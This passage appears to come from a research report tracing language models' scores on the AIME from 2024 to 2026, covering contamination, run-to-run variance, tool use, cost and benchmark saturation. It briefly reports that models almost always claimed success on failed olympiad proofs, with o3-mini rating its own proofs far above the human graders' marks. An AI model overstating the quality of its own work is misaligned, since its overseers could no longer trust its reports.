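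Many models were above the line, often by 10–20%. The most extreme was QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba. The paper puts it about 40% above the level expected from human results, down from nearly 60% in the first version, from May 2025. It is unclear whether these figures are percentage points or relative increases. QwQ-32B-Preview scored 33% on the 2025 exam, so the human line would predict about 30% for 2024. Adding 60 percentage points would give 90%, well above what o1 scored with one answer per problem. If the figures are relative increases, its 2024 score was between 42% and 48%, which is more plausible but still suspiciously high.

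Microsoft researchers tested several models on both the 2024 and 2025 exams, which allows a separate check in percentage points. Their *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) introduced two reasoning models with 14 billion parameters and compared them with larger ones. The researchers averaged scores over five runs on the 2024 exam and 50 on the 2025 exam.

| Model | 2024 AIME | 2025 AIME | Difference in points |
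|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high) | 88.0% | 82.5% | −5.5 |
| o1 | 74.6% | 71.4% | −3.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.7% | 70.4% | −8.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B | 69.3% | 51.5% | −17.8 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 74.6% | 63.1% | −11.5 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 81.3% | 78.0% | −3.3 |
| Average student | 37.8% | 41.3% | +3.5 |

All six models scored lower on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 exam, while students scored slightly higher. If the students' gain is a fair measure of the change in difficulty, the models' 2024 scores overstated their ability by about 7 to 21 points. The correction may be smaller for high scores, which most of the models had.

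### What could explain the gap

Memorisation is one explanation, and results from the HMMT support it. *MathArena* includes the same chart for that contest, and the gap between the years is much smaller. The paper suggests that the HMMT is less prominent and therefore less likely to appear in training data.

Tuning could produce the same pattern even if the training data contained no AIME problems. The *MathArena* paper counts this as contamination too, so its test can't distinguish between the two. Microsoft, for example, reports that it made Phi-4-reasoning-plus by running reinforcement learning on Phi-4-reasoning and keeping the version with the highest score on the 2024 AIME. That choice favours versions that happen to do well on those 30 problems. The effect seems small in this case, since Phi-4-reasoning-plus scored only 3.3 points lower on the new exam.

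*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* found more worrying cases among small models. LIMR, a reinforcement learning method, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the 2024 exam from 20.7% to 30.7%, but the score on the 2025 exam fell from 8.7% to 7.8%. Another method, Oat-Zero, added 7.3 points on the 2024 exam and 0.1 on the 2025 exam. A harder exam might shrink such gains but is less likely to erase them. The researchers concluded that the training had overfitted to existing tests.

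Contamination may not explain all of the gap. Abdin and colleagues removed the 2024 AIME problems from the training data for Phi-4-reasoning, and the model still scored 11.5 points lower on the 2025 exam. The result isn't decisive, because a filter can miss reworded problems and the training solutions came from o3-mini, which may have been trained on the originals.

Their tests of models on AIME problems from 1983 to 2025 are more informative. Most models did substantially worse on two years, 1994 and 2025. The 1994 problems have been public for decades, so memorisation should have made that exam one of the easier ones. Some exams are evidently harder for language models for reasons unrelated to memorisation, and the 2025 exam may be one of them.

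That many models were above the human line doesn't prove contamination, because they all took the same two exams. If the 2024 problems happened to suit language models in general, every model would appear contaminated. R1's score dropped by 8.3 points, but the variation between Microsoft's runs implies that the choice of problems alone could easily move its score by about 10 points from one exam to the next, even with unlimited runs.

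The human baseline may also be inaccurate, since stronger students or leaked answers could have raised the 2025 human scores. In that case, some of the models' drop would be due to harder problems.

The comparison is good evidence that 2024 scores were higher than models would get on new problems, typically by about 10 points. It is much weaker evidence that any particular model had memorised the answers.

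### Older versions of the 2025 problems

The *MathArena* researchers used Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web, to look for earlier versions of the 2025 AIME problems. They found similar forms of eight of the 30 problems, five on the AIME I and three on the AIME II. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a co-author of Microsoft's report, had already pointed out two of them.

The closest match is for Problem 1 of the AIME I, which asks for the bases in which 17 divides 97. Someone had asked on Quora in which bases b + 7 divides 9b + 7, which is the same problem after one line of algebra. For Problem 6, about a trapezoid drawn around a circle, the search found a homework question with the same shape but different measurements. A model that had learned the solution to either online question could reuse it with little extra work.

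The researchers think that most of the eight are easier problems and that they don't affect the overall results. A worst-case calculation supports this for the best models. If these models had solved all eight on every attempt purely because of the older versions, o3-mini on its high setting would still have solved 82% of the other 22 problems, o1 75% and R1 59%.

Access to the older versions can't have been enough by itself, either. GPT-4o also learned from large amounts of web text, but it solved only 3.5 of the 30 problems on average, so it must have failed more than half of the eight.

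### How much scores vary between runs

*A Sober Look* measured the effect of chance by running nine small models 20 times each on the 2024 exam. Only the random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices, changed between runs. The paper reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points in the scores.

The upper figure, 15 points, is too high to be a standard deviation. If a model's answers to the 30 problems are independent, the standard deviation between runs can't exceed 0.5 / √30, or 9.1 points, which requires an even chance of solving every problem. A later table in the same paper, based on ten runs per model, lists no standard deviation above 8.9 points for the 2024 exam. The 15 points are more likely the difference between a model's best and worst scores.

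Besides chance, the testing setup also affected scores. The researchers ran the same models on five computer clusters with different hardware, and one model's average differed by up to 8 points between them. Adjusting the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's word choices, changed scores by up to 15 points. Switching from one testing program to another lowered one model's score from 22.2% to 17.7%.

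Variation this large can make a model appear to improve when it hasn't. The developers of OpenRS, a group of small models, had reported that reinforcement learning produced gains of 10 to 15% on several tests, including the AIME. When the researchers reran the models under standard conditions, they found no statistically significant improvement. They recommend at least ten runs for a test as short as the AIME.

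These models had 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, and most scored between 20% and 55%, where chance affects scores more than it does near 100%. Abdin and colleagues showed that stronger models' scores vary too. Over 50 runs on the 2025 exam, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B scored from 30% to 70% and o3-mini from 70% to 100%, so o3-mini could have solved anywhere from 21 to all 30 problems in a single run. Two averages of five runs each could still differ by 5 to 10 points.

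*MathArena* expressed more confidence in its four runs. It sampled 100 solutions to each HMMT problem from four models, divided them into 25 sets of four, and found that the sets' averages were close together. The two findings are compatible because averaging four runs halves the standard deviation, which would reduce Microsoft's single-run figure for o3-mini on the AIME from 4.9 points to about 2.5. That is precise enough to tell a strong model from a weak one, but not to rank two models a few points apart.

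The two groups' results on the 2025 exam agree closely for R1, which scored 70.0% in one and 70.4% in the other. o3-mini scored 86.7% and 82.5%, a difference that chance could produce. o1 scored 81.7% and 71.4%, a gap of about three and a half standard errors. The test conditions probably differed. Microsoft's researchers gave o1 a plainer prompt than the other models, because asking it to reason step by step tended to trigger refusals, and they may have used a different effort setting.

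Because of such disagreements, the *MathArena* team now tries to reproduce a developer's results first and publishes its own only after explaining or resolving any discrepancy, according to its follow-up paper, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026).

This noise could not account for the rise in scores since 2024. Even with Microsoft's lower figure for o1, the gap between GPT-4o and o1 on the 2025 exam is 60 points. If each score came from a single run with the largest possible standard error, 9.1 points, the standard error of the difference would be about 13 points, and the gap would be more than four and a half times that. But noise can easily change the order of the leading models, so a lead of one problem is almost no evidence that one model is better than another.

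### Full proofs on the 2025 olympiad

In March 2025 many of the same researchers tested whether the models could also write the proofs that the USAMO requires. Within hours of the contest on 19 and 20 March, they gave its six problems to six reasoning models, including o3-mini, R1 and o1-pro.

Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, asked each model for a complete, detailed proof of every problem and collected four attempts. The four graders were all former members of their national team for the International Mathematical Olympiad or finalists for a place on one. Two graders independently marked each solution out of seven points, with partial credit for real progress, and the maximum total was 42. The graders did not know which of the six models had written each solution.

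All six models scored below 5%. R1 averaged 2.0 points out of 42. o3-mini, which had solved 87% of the AIME problems a month earlier, scored lowest, with 0.9 points, or about 2%. In *Reports of LLMs mastering math have been greatly exaggerated*, the cognitive scientist Marcus called the results dismal and stressed that the problems were too new to have leaked into training data.

The models scored lower on the olympiad than on the AIME partly because its problems are harder. A student can do well on the AIME and still solve very little at the olympiad. The graders' notes show that the models were also specifically weak at proof. The most common errors were flawed logic and unjustified steps, and o3-mini often skipped essential steps by calling them trivial. The models were generally strong in algebra and arithmetic, which matter a lot on the AIME.

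Problem 5 shows how a solver can find an answer without being able to prove it. It asks for every positive integer k that makes the following expression a whole number for all positive integers n:

(1 / (n + 1)) × (C(n,0)ᵏ + C(n,1)ᵏ + … + C(n,n)ᵏ)

C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. When n is 2, these numbers are 1, 2 and 1, and the expression becomes

(2ᵏ + 2) / 3

For k = 1, 2, 3 and 4 this gives 4/3, 2, 10/3 and 6. Only the even values of k give an integer, so a solver might correctly guess that the answer is all even numbers. If the AIME had asked for the sum of all such k up to 30, this guess would give 240 and earn full credit. At the olympiad the solver has to prove that every even k works for every n, and testing a few values of n doesn't do that.

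Petrov and colleagues found that models often treated a pattern in small cases as if it held in general. They partly blamed reinforcement learning that rewards only a final answer. Many models put an answer in a box even when the problem didn't ask for one, which was one sign of this training. On Problem 5, Alibaba's QwQ worked out that all even numbers satisfy the condition and then boxed only the number 2.

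A correct AIME answer is good evidence that a model has done something right, since blind guesses almost never succeed. On some problems, such as the one about 17 and 97 written in an unknown base, the calculation that produces the answer is also nearly a complete proof. On others, the model may reach the answer from a pattern it could not justify. A high AIME score therefore shows that a model is good at finding answers, but not how often it could justify them.

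The models were also poor at judging their own proofs. Human contestants usually know when they have failed to solve a problem, but the models almost always claimed success. When the researchers had o3-mini grade the proofs using a marking scheme and a correct solution, it gave its own proofs an average of 19.5 points out of 42, while the human graders had given them 0.9.

The researchers later added newer models, but the grading of their solutions was not fully anonymous. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 25%, and o3 and o4-mini scored slightly less. The 28 May update of R1 scored 30%, the highest of all. These models earned most of their points on Problems 1 and 4, the two easiest.

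Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* offers a more hopeful reading of the March results. Its author had argued at the time that o3-mini already had much of what it needed to solve many of the olympiad problems, and that minor improvements could be enough. Since then, unreleased models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, according to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*. GPT-5.5 later scored 98% on the 2026 USAMO, according to *Beyond Benchmarks*.

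## March 2025 to April 2026: above ninety percent and the end of the exam as a test

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, six weeks after students took the second of that year's AIME papers. Kavukcuoglu (2025), in *Gemini 2.5*, announced that the model led others on the 2025 exam when each model gave a single answer. Buntz (2025), in *Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro model tops LMArena by close to 40 points*, reported that it scored 86.7% on the 2025 exam, or 26 of 30 problems, and 92.0% on the 2024 exam. The lead was thin, since *MathArena* had already measured the same 86.7% for OpenAI's o3-mini in February.

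Google limited its claim to single answers because a rival had a higher score with voting. According to Google DeepMind, Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, scored 77.3% on the 2025 exam with one answer per problem and 93.3% with a vote among 64 answers. Voting raised the score by almost five problems out of 30, about twice the gain for o1 on the 2024 exam.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini

On 16 April OpenAI released o3, which it had previewed in December, and a smaller, cheaper model called o4-mini. On the 2025 AIME, without tools, o4-mini scored 92.7% and o3 scored 88.9%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025).

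| Model | Developer, 2025 exam | *MathArena*, 2025 exam | Vals AI, 2024 and 2025 exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.7% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| o3 | 88.9% | 89.2% | 85.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.7% | 91.7% | 83.7% |

The developers' scores and *MathArena*'s differ by at most one percentage point, or a third of a problem out of 30. Vals AI's scores are lower, by as much as nine points for o4-mini. Half of Vals AI's test consists of the 2024 problems, on which models usually did better, so the choice of exams can't explain the gap. Chance is also unlikely to explain it, since both testers averaged several runs.

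The most likely cause is the effort setting. *MathArena* ran o4-mini at all three settings and got 61.7% on low, 84.2% on medium and 91.7% on high. Vals AI's 83.7% is close to the medium score. In Vals AI's runs, o4-mini used about 5,900 tokens per problem, half as many as the older o3-mini, which scored 86.5%. If Vals AI ran o3-mini on high and its two successors on medium, that would explain why the oldest of the three models ranks first.

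More reasoning effort also brought smaller gains near the top of the scale. Raising o4-mini's effort from low to medium multiplied its cost by about 2.4 and added 22.5 points, while raising it from medium to high multiplied the cost by 2.2 and added 7.5 points.

Google DeepMind reported that a May update to Gemini scored 83.0% on the 2025 exam and a June update scored 88.0%. The drop in May and the recovery in June each amount to between one and two problems out of 30, so chance may account for much of both.

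o4-mini's 92.7% was the first single-answer score above 90% on the 2025 exam without tools. It equals 13.9 problems out of 15. By the 2010 score counts, with and without a correction for the higher mean in 2025, this is between the 98th and 99.7th percentiles of students who took the exam. The upper part of that range is more likely, because the score is more than a problem above the 12.7 or so that a student needed to enter the top 1% in 2025.

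### From Grok 4 to Gemini 3.1 Pro

The table lists the leading models' scores over the next ten months. All are for the 2025 exam except Vals AI's, which cover both 2024 and 2025. A dash marks a setting the table does not cover.

| Released | Model | Source of the score | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 86.7% | – |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | 88.9% | 98.4% |
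| 16 April 2025 | o4-mini | OpenAI | 92.7% | 99.5% |
| 9 July 2025 | Grok 4 | xAI | 91.7% | 98–99% |
| 9 July 2025 | Grok 4 Heavy | xAI | – | 100% |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 94.6% | – |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Vals AI | 96.7% | – |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | Vals AI | 96.9% | – |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Vals AI | 98.1% | – |

xAI published its AIME scores in a chart, which Weights & Biases, a software company, wrote out as text. Grok 4 Heavy runs several copies of the model in parallel and compares their results, so its 100% reflects many attempts per problem as well as tools.

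Independent testers got similar results for the newer models. *MathArena* measured 90.8% for Grok 4 and 95.0% for GPT-5, and Vals AI measured 90.6% and 93.4%. Artificial Analysis measured 99.0% for GPT-5.2 on the 2025 exam at the model's highest effort setting.

All of these models came out after the 2025 exam, so some of its problems may have been in their training data. The developers mostly credit more reinforcement learning for the scores. OpenAI (2025) used about ten times as much compute as before, both to train o3 and to have it answer questions. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) describes a similar increase, on a cluster of 200,000 graphics processors. xAI also expanded its training questions from mainly mathematics and programming to many other subjects where a program can check the answers.

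Models without a separate reasoning stage improved too. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, scored 46.4% on the 2025 exam, or about seven of the 15 problems, compared with six for the median student.

By August 2025 the AIME separated the best models poorly. GPT-5 scored 1.9 percentage points higher than o4-mini, about half a problem out of 30. On that year's Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, GPT-5 scored 93.3% and o4-mini 85.0%, a gap more than four times as large.

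### What a Python interpreter changes

Being able to run Python code while working raised o3's score on the 2025 exam by 9.5 percentage points, or almost three problems out of 30, and o4-mini's by 6.8 points, or about two problems. When each model answered every problem eight times and its most common answer counted, both got all 30 right.

OpenAI called o4-mini's 99.5% close to saturating the test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s new o3 and o4-mini models reason with images and tools*. But OpenAI noted that having a computer makes the exam meaningfully easier, and warned against comparing these scores with those of models without tools. It repeated the warning when it released GPT-5.

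The 2025 problem about cubes shows how much easier. It asks how many ordered triples (a, b, c) of whole numbers from 1 to 729 make a³ + b³ + c³ a multiple of 2,187. When Epoch AI evaluated Grok 4, in a study that xAI had commissioned, no model had yet solved this problem without tools. Five lines of Python solve it:

```python
from collections import Counter
cubes = [a**3 % 2187 for a in range(1, 730)]
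count = Counter(cubes)
total = sum(count[-(r + s) % 2187] for r in cubes for s in cubes)
print(total % 1000)
```

The second line lists each cube's remainder after division by 2,187, and the third counts how often each remainder occurs. The fourth goes through every pair of values for a and b, works out which remainder c³ must have, and looks up how many values of c give it. A laptop can check all 531,441 pairs in about a second. The total is 885,735, so the program prints 735, the correct answer.

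Without a computer, a student has to find some structure in the problem. A cube leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 8 when divided by 9, and the remainder is 0 only when the number being cubed is a multiple of 3. The three cubes must add up to a multiple of 9, so either exactly one of the original numbers is a multiple of 3, or all three are.

Suppose exactly one is. It can be a, b or c, and it has 243 possible values. One of the other two numbers can be any of the 486 that are not multiples of 3. The last number then has only one possible value, which is the hard step to prove. This case gives

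3 × 243 × 486 = 354,294

If all three are multiples of 3, the student can divide each by 3. That leaves three numbers up to 243 whose cubes must add up to a multiple of 81, and the same two cases arise again. If exactly one of the smaller numbers is a multiple of 3, the last number has nine possible values:

3 × 81 × 162 × 9 = 354,294

If all three are again multiples of 3, dividing once more leaves numbers up to 81 whose sum must be a multiple of 3. The first two can be anything, and a third of the values work for the last:

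81 × 81 × 27 = 177,147

The three counts add up to 885,735. The program computes this total without the remainders modulo 9, the repeated division or the hard step. Epoch AI concluded that readers should disregard AIME scores achieved with coding tools, because the exam's writers meant the problems to be solved by hand.

Tools also reversed the usual pattern of higher scores on the older exam. OpenAI published scores with tools for both years, and all four models that used them did better on the newer exam.

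| Model, with tools | 2024 exam | 2025 exam |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 95.2% | 98.4% |
| o4-mini | 98.7% | 99.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 96.6% | 97.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 96.0% | 98.7% |

(OpenAI lets anyone download the last two models.) Without tools, most models had scored lower on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 exam. One possible reason is that the 2025 papers had more problems with long calculations or many cases, which a program handles easily. In that case, memorisation of the 2024 problems would explain less of the earlier drop. But the differences in the table are all less than one problem out of 30, so the evidence is weak.

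### The problems that models still missed

Epoch AI used *MathArena*'s results to compare scores on the 2025 problems, grouped by their position on the exam. Several models scored above 95% on every group from Problem 1 to Problem 13. GPT-5 had the best score on Problems 14 and 15, at 69%.

There were only four such problems, with four attempts at each, so 69% is 11 correct answers out of 16. GPT-5's overall score of 95.0% is 114 out of 120. If both figures come from the same runs, five of its six wrong answers were on the last two problems of a paper, and it made one mistake in 104 attempts at the rest.

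GPT-5 solved each of the 30 problems at least once in four attempts, so Epoch AI attributes its remaining errors to unreliability rather than a lack of ability.

The subject of a problem mattered as well. *MathArena* sorted the problems from several 2025 contests, including the AIME, into four areas.

| Model | Algebra | Number theory | Geometry | Combinatorics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (high) | 92.0% | 92.0% | 84.5% | 83.1% |
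| o4-mini (high) | 94.1% | 92.0% | 81.5% | 84.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.3% | 90.9% | 81.0% | 76.2% |

Combinatorics is the mathematics of counting and arranging things. A likely reason for the pattern is that many algebra problems begin with an equation, while a solver in geometry or combinatorics often has to turn a picture or an arrangement into equations first.

Epoch AI gives an example from the OTIS Mock AIME, a practice exam in the same format. Someone cuts a cardboard equilateral triangle into six pieces with three equal cuts through the centre, flips three of the pieces over and rearranges all six into a larger triangle with a hexagonal hole. Given the side lengths of the hole, the solver has to find the length of the cuts. A person can label the lengths on the diagram and write down five fairly simple relationships between them. Models usually use coordinates, and following every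 corner through the flips and moves takes a very long calculation. At the time of the Grok 4 study, this was one of four problems out of 105, across three contests, that no model had solved. Epoch AI expected models to solve it soon by the same laborious methods.

### Tokens, time and cost per problem

A student has an average of 12 minutes per problem. Vals AI recorded how long models took and how many tokens they used. The costs below are the number of tokens multiplied by the listed output price, excluding the short problem text.

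| Model | Score | Tokens per problem | Time per problem | Price per million output tokens | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 71.5% | 11,080 | 2 min 57 s | $60 | 66 cents |
| o3 | 85.3% | 7,610 | 4 min 26 s | $8 | 6 cents |
| Grok 4 Fast | 91.3% | 8,780 | 35 s | $0.50 | 0.4 cents |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 98.1% | 10,690 | 1 min 45 s | $12 | 13 cents |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took about a seventh of a student's average time. At these prices, one 15-problem paper cost about $10 with o1, $1.90 with Gemini and less than 7 cents with Grok 4 Fast, which xAI released in September 2025.

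The times reflect the developers' computers more than the models' reasoning. For example, o3 wrote fewer tokens than o1 but took longer. The prices also changed. In June 2025 Google DeepMind listed o3 at $40 per million output tokens, five times the price in Vals AI's table. At $40, o3 would have cost about 30 cents per problem.

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 98.1%, compared with 71.5% for o1, making about a fifteenth as many errors while using slightly fewer tokens. Companies divide text into tokens differently, so the token comparison is approximate, but longer working can't explain much of the improvement. The first reasoning models had gained a lot from writing more, but their successors made better use of about the same amount of text, which suggests better training.

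### Vals AI archives the test

Vals AI graded 480 answers per model, eight for each of the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 exams.

In the final ranking, dated 16 April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was first with 98.13%, or 471 correct answers out of 480. GPT-5.2 and Muse Spark tied for second with 465. Of the 96 models on the list, 27 scored above 90% and 12 above 95%.

Vals AI stopped testing new models on the exam because the top scores were too close to the maximum to tell the models apart. In its tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7, with extended reasoning, scored 95.4%, 95.6% and 96.3%, a gain of four correct answers out of 480 over two releases. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got one fewer answer right than GPT-5.2.

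Gemini's lead of six answers over GPT-5.2 is also too small to show that it was better at mathematics. With so few errors left, a single problem can decide the order, because a model that fails it in all eight runs loses eight answers. Gemini gave only nine wrong answers, so there can be at most one problem that it failed in every run.

The *MathArena* researchers had predicted that contests graded only on final answers might become saturated as early as 2026.

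### The 2026 exam

The 2026 papers gave testers 30 new problems, but by then few leading developers seemed interested. On 18 March 2026 Inspect Evals found no public results to compare with its own, which covered only two small OpenAI models. GPT-5 nano scored 76.7%, lower than the 85.2% OpenAI reported for it on the 2025 exam, but OpenAI used the high effort setting.

The newer GPT-5.4 nano scored only 40.0% on the 2026 exam, compared with 88.8% in Vals AI's test of the older problems. Memorisation is unlikely to explain a gap of almost 49 points. Inspect Evals' published command specifies the model but not an effort setting, so GPT-5.4 nano may have run with little or no reasoning.

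Developers of other models did report scores on the new exam. In May 2026 LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, listed scores for 12 models. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored highest at 96.4%, and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Plus and Zhipu AI's GLM-5.1 followed at 95.3% each. Chinese companies, including ByteDance, made all of the top seven models.

The best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scored between 96% and 98% on the older problems, so they would probably have ranked near the top of this list if the companies had published results. Their absence suggests that the companies had largely stopped using the AIME to promote new models, although the site may have missed some scores.

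The exam still appeared in some model announcements. By June 2026 the highest score on the 2026 problems had reached 99.2%, according to LLM Reference, a similar site, which would be 119 correct answers out of 120 if the tester ran the exam four times. In October a developer called Reflection still included the 2026 AIME in the documentation for its new model, Beam 1.0.

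## How many months the crossing took

With one answer per problem and no tools, the best public models rose from the bottom fifth of AIME qualifiers to roughly the top 1% in about nine months. The rise began after GPT-4o's release in May 2024, and o3-mini reached the higher level in January 2025. o4-mini passed 90% on the 2025 exam that April, 11 months after GPT-4o. Counted from GPT-4's release in March 2023, these intervals are about 23 and 25 months.

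### The start, the middle and the end

OpenAI published no AIME score for GPT-4. The model's successors, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, scored in the bottom fifth of students, and GPT-4 would probably have done no better.

The crossing is shortest when measured from GPT-4o because that model came out just before scores rose. Measuring from GPT-4 adds a long period with little change at the top. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's general index of model capability for about a year, longer than any model since, while o1 led for just over three months. GPT-4 is therefore the better starting point for measuring how long models stayed near the bottom of the student range, and GPT-4o is better for measuring how fast they then moved through it.

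The midpoint is the median student's score, which was five problems out of 15 in 2024 and six in 2025. The end point could reasonably be either the score needed to enter the top 1% of students, about 12.7 problems in 2025, or a score of 90% on the 2025 exam, which is 13.5 problems.

The table gives the first dates for a single answer without tools. Months are counted from 13 May 2024 for GPT-4o to the date of public release. The starting date comes from AI Stats, a site that tracks benchmark scores.

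| Milestone | First announced | First available to the public | Months from GPT-4o | Months from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the median student | 12 September 2024 (o1-preview, o1-mini and o1) | 12 September 2024 (o1-preview and o1-mini) | 4.0 | 18 |
| Top 1% of students | 20 December 2024 (o3 preview, uncertain) | 31 January 2025 (o3-mini, high effort) | 8.6 | 23 |
| 90% on the 2025 exam | 16 April 2025 (o4-mini) | 16 April 2025 (o4-mini) | 11.1 | 25 |

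The December date is uncertain because the o3 preview's 96.7% probably came from voting among 64 answers. If voting added nine points, as it did for o1, the single-answer score was about 88%, or 13.2 problems. That would be just enough for the top 1%, which required 13 problems in both 2010 and 2023, and the crossing from GPT-4o would shorten to 7.3 months.

### How far each date could move

The date when models passed the median student is the most certain. OpenAI's tables list scores of 42.0% and 44.6% for o1-preview on the 2024 exam, and Beebom's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT Pro* lists 50% from a December chart. All three are above the median student's 33%. o1-mini, released the same day as o1-preview, scored 70%. Even if earlier exposure to the 2024 problems inflated that score by 21 points, the largest gap in Microsoft's comparison of the two exams, o1-mini would still be well above the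 median.

New problems also provide indirect evidence. OpenAI described o3-mini on its low setting as comparable to o1-mini on the 2024 exam. On the 2025 exam, o3-mini at that setting scored 48.3%, more than one problem above that year's median.

The top-1% date is much less certain. The entry score on the 2025 exam was about 84.4%, and o3-mini on high effort scored 86.7% according to *MathArena*, 86.5% according to OpenAI and 82.5% according to Microsoft. For the 2024 exam, OpenAI gave o3-mini's score as 83.6% in the text description of the chart in its original announcement, but as 87.3% in a later chart. Thirteen problems out of 15 is 86.7%, so o3-mini qualifies under the later figure but not the earlier one.

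o1 pro mode may have reached this level earlier. It scored 86% on the 2024 exam when OpenAI released it on 5 December 2024, and The Algorithmic Bridge describes the chart with that score as showing first attempts. But Interconnects cites a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pro mode works by generating several answers in parallel and choosing the most common. A user receives one answer, but the system has already held a vote. At the other extreme, a reader who doubts both o1 pro mode and o3-mini could wait for o4-mini, which was clearly above the entry score in April 2025. The top-1% date therefore falls between December 2024 and April 2025, or 7 to 11 months after GPT-4o.

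OpenAI measured o4-mini at 92.7% and *MathArena* measured it at 91.7%, so the model probably did pass 90% on these particular problems. Its expected score on similar exams is less certain, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 78% to 98% around the 92.7% figure. For anyone who wants a larger margin, August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 94.6%, is a safer date for passing 90%, and would make the crossing 15 months from GPT-4o.

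Contamination seems to matter less here. After students took the 2025 AIME I, Lemmata's *AI did well on the 2025 AIME* (2025) found that the models' results were in line with their 2024 scores, and took this as some reassurance that memorisation had not inflated the earlier scores. Later comparisons did find a gap between the two years, typically about 10 points. Still, using the 2024 exam would make the 90% date only three weeks earlier, 25 March, when Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92.0%.

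The number of months changes more if an exam counts as fresh only for models released before it. No model released before the 2025 AIME scored above 90% on it with a single answer, and o4-mini came out nine weeks after the AIME II. Under that rule, the milestone could not have come before February 2026, 21 months after GPT-4o. Most of that delay would come from the exam's annual schedule, since there was no new AIME to test o4-mini on until then.

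The dates depend most on the sampling method. With re-ranking of 1,000 answers, o1 scored 13.9 out of 15 in September 2024, so it passed the median, the top 1% and 90% on the same day, four months after GPT-4o. If re-ranking 256 answers counts, Alibaba's specialised model Qwen2-Math passed the median a month earlier, in August. The o3 preview passed the top 1% and 90% in December with a vote among 64 answers. On the 2025 exam, the first voted score above 90% was probably the 93.3% for Grok 3, which xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) introduced on 19 February. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* (2025) reports that the smaller Grok 3 mini got 90.8% in the same way, and that xAI used these voted scores to claim a lead over OpenAI.

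### A jump followed by slower gains

A model that scores 90% can gain at most another 10 percentage points, so percentages make late progress look small. Log-odds correct for some of this. If p is the share of problems solved, the odds of a correct answer are p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are

L = ln( p / (1 − p) )

On the 2024 exam, GPT-4o scored 9.3% (L = −2.28) and o1 scored 74.4% (L = 1.07). According to *OpenAI debuts o3-pro*, a DeepLearning.AI news item, the version of o3 released in April 2025 scored 90% on its first try at medium effort (L = 2.20).

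The log-odds of a correct answer rose by 3.34 in the 4.0 months from GPT-4o to o1, or 0.83 a month. They rose by 1.13 in the 7.1 months from o1's announcement to o3's release, or 0.16 a month. This means the odds rose 28-fold in the first period and about threefold in the second.

This fivefold difference in pace depends on debatable choices, such as which date to use for o1. OpenAI announced it in September but did not release it until December, when a newer version scored 79.2%. The 2025 exam allows another comparison, on problems that neither GPT-4o nor o1 could have learned in training.

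| Scores and dates used | GPT-4o to o1, per month | o1 to o3, per month | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 exam, with o1 dated to its announcement | 0.83 | 0.16 | 5.2 |
| 2024 exam, with o1 dated to its release | 0.53 | 0.20 | 2.7 |
| 2025 exam, *MathArena* scores, release dates | 0.52 | 0.14 | 3.7 |
| The same, with Microsoft's lower score for o1 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 1.6 |

In every row, progress was faster in the first period, but by very different amounts. One more or one fewer correct answer from o3 on the 2024 exam would change the first ratio to about 4 or 7.

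The exam's maximum score of 100% also limits what the comparison can detect. To match the first pace in the top row, o3 would have needed to score 99.9%, which a tester could not distinguish from 100% without hundreds of attempts. In the second row, it would have needed 97.5%, which was measurable, but it scored lower.

Averaging over a longer period makes the rise look steadier because it combines more than a year of small changes with one large step. If GPT-4 would have scored about the same as GPT-4o, the average gain from March 2023 to September 2024 was 0.19 a month, close to the pace after o1. A version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained for mathematics had already solved seven of the 30 problems in 2024. Starting from its 23% reduces the step to o1 from 3.34 to 2.26, which is still twice the later gain from o1 to o3.

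The public record looks like a jump followed by slower gains. Progress inside OpenAI was probably smoother. Its training chart for o1 shows accuracy rising gradually with more computation, but OpenAI never released the models from the lower part of that curve.

### METR's three-month doubling time

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tracks progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimated that the length of the problems models could solve on a practice version of the AIME was doubling about every three months.

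The problems came from the OTIS Mock AIME, which is written by students in an olympiad training programme. Epoch AI's *OTIS Mock AIME 2024-2025* combines three of these exams into a set of 45 problems. Epoch AI had recorded each model's success rate on each problem, so METR could check whether problems that should take people longer were also harder for models.

METR's measure is the 50% time horizon: the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Leaving out the 1-in-1,000 chance of a lucky guess, its model of success can be written as

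P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β log₂(h / t)))

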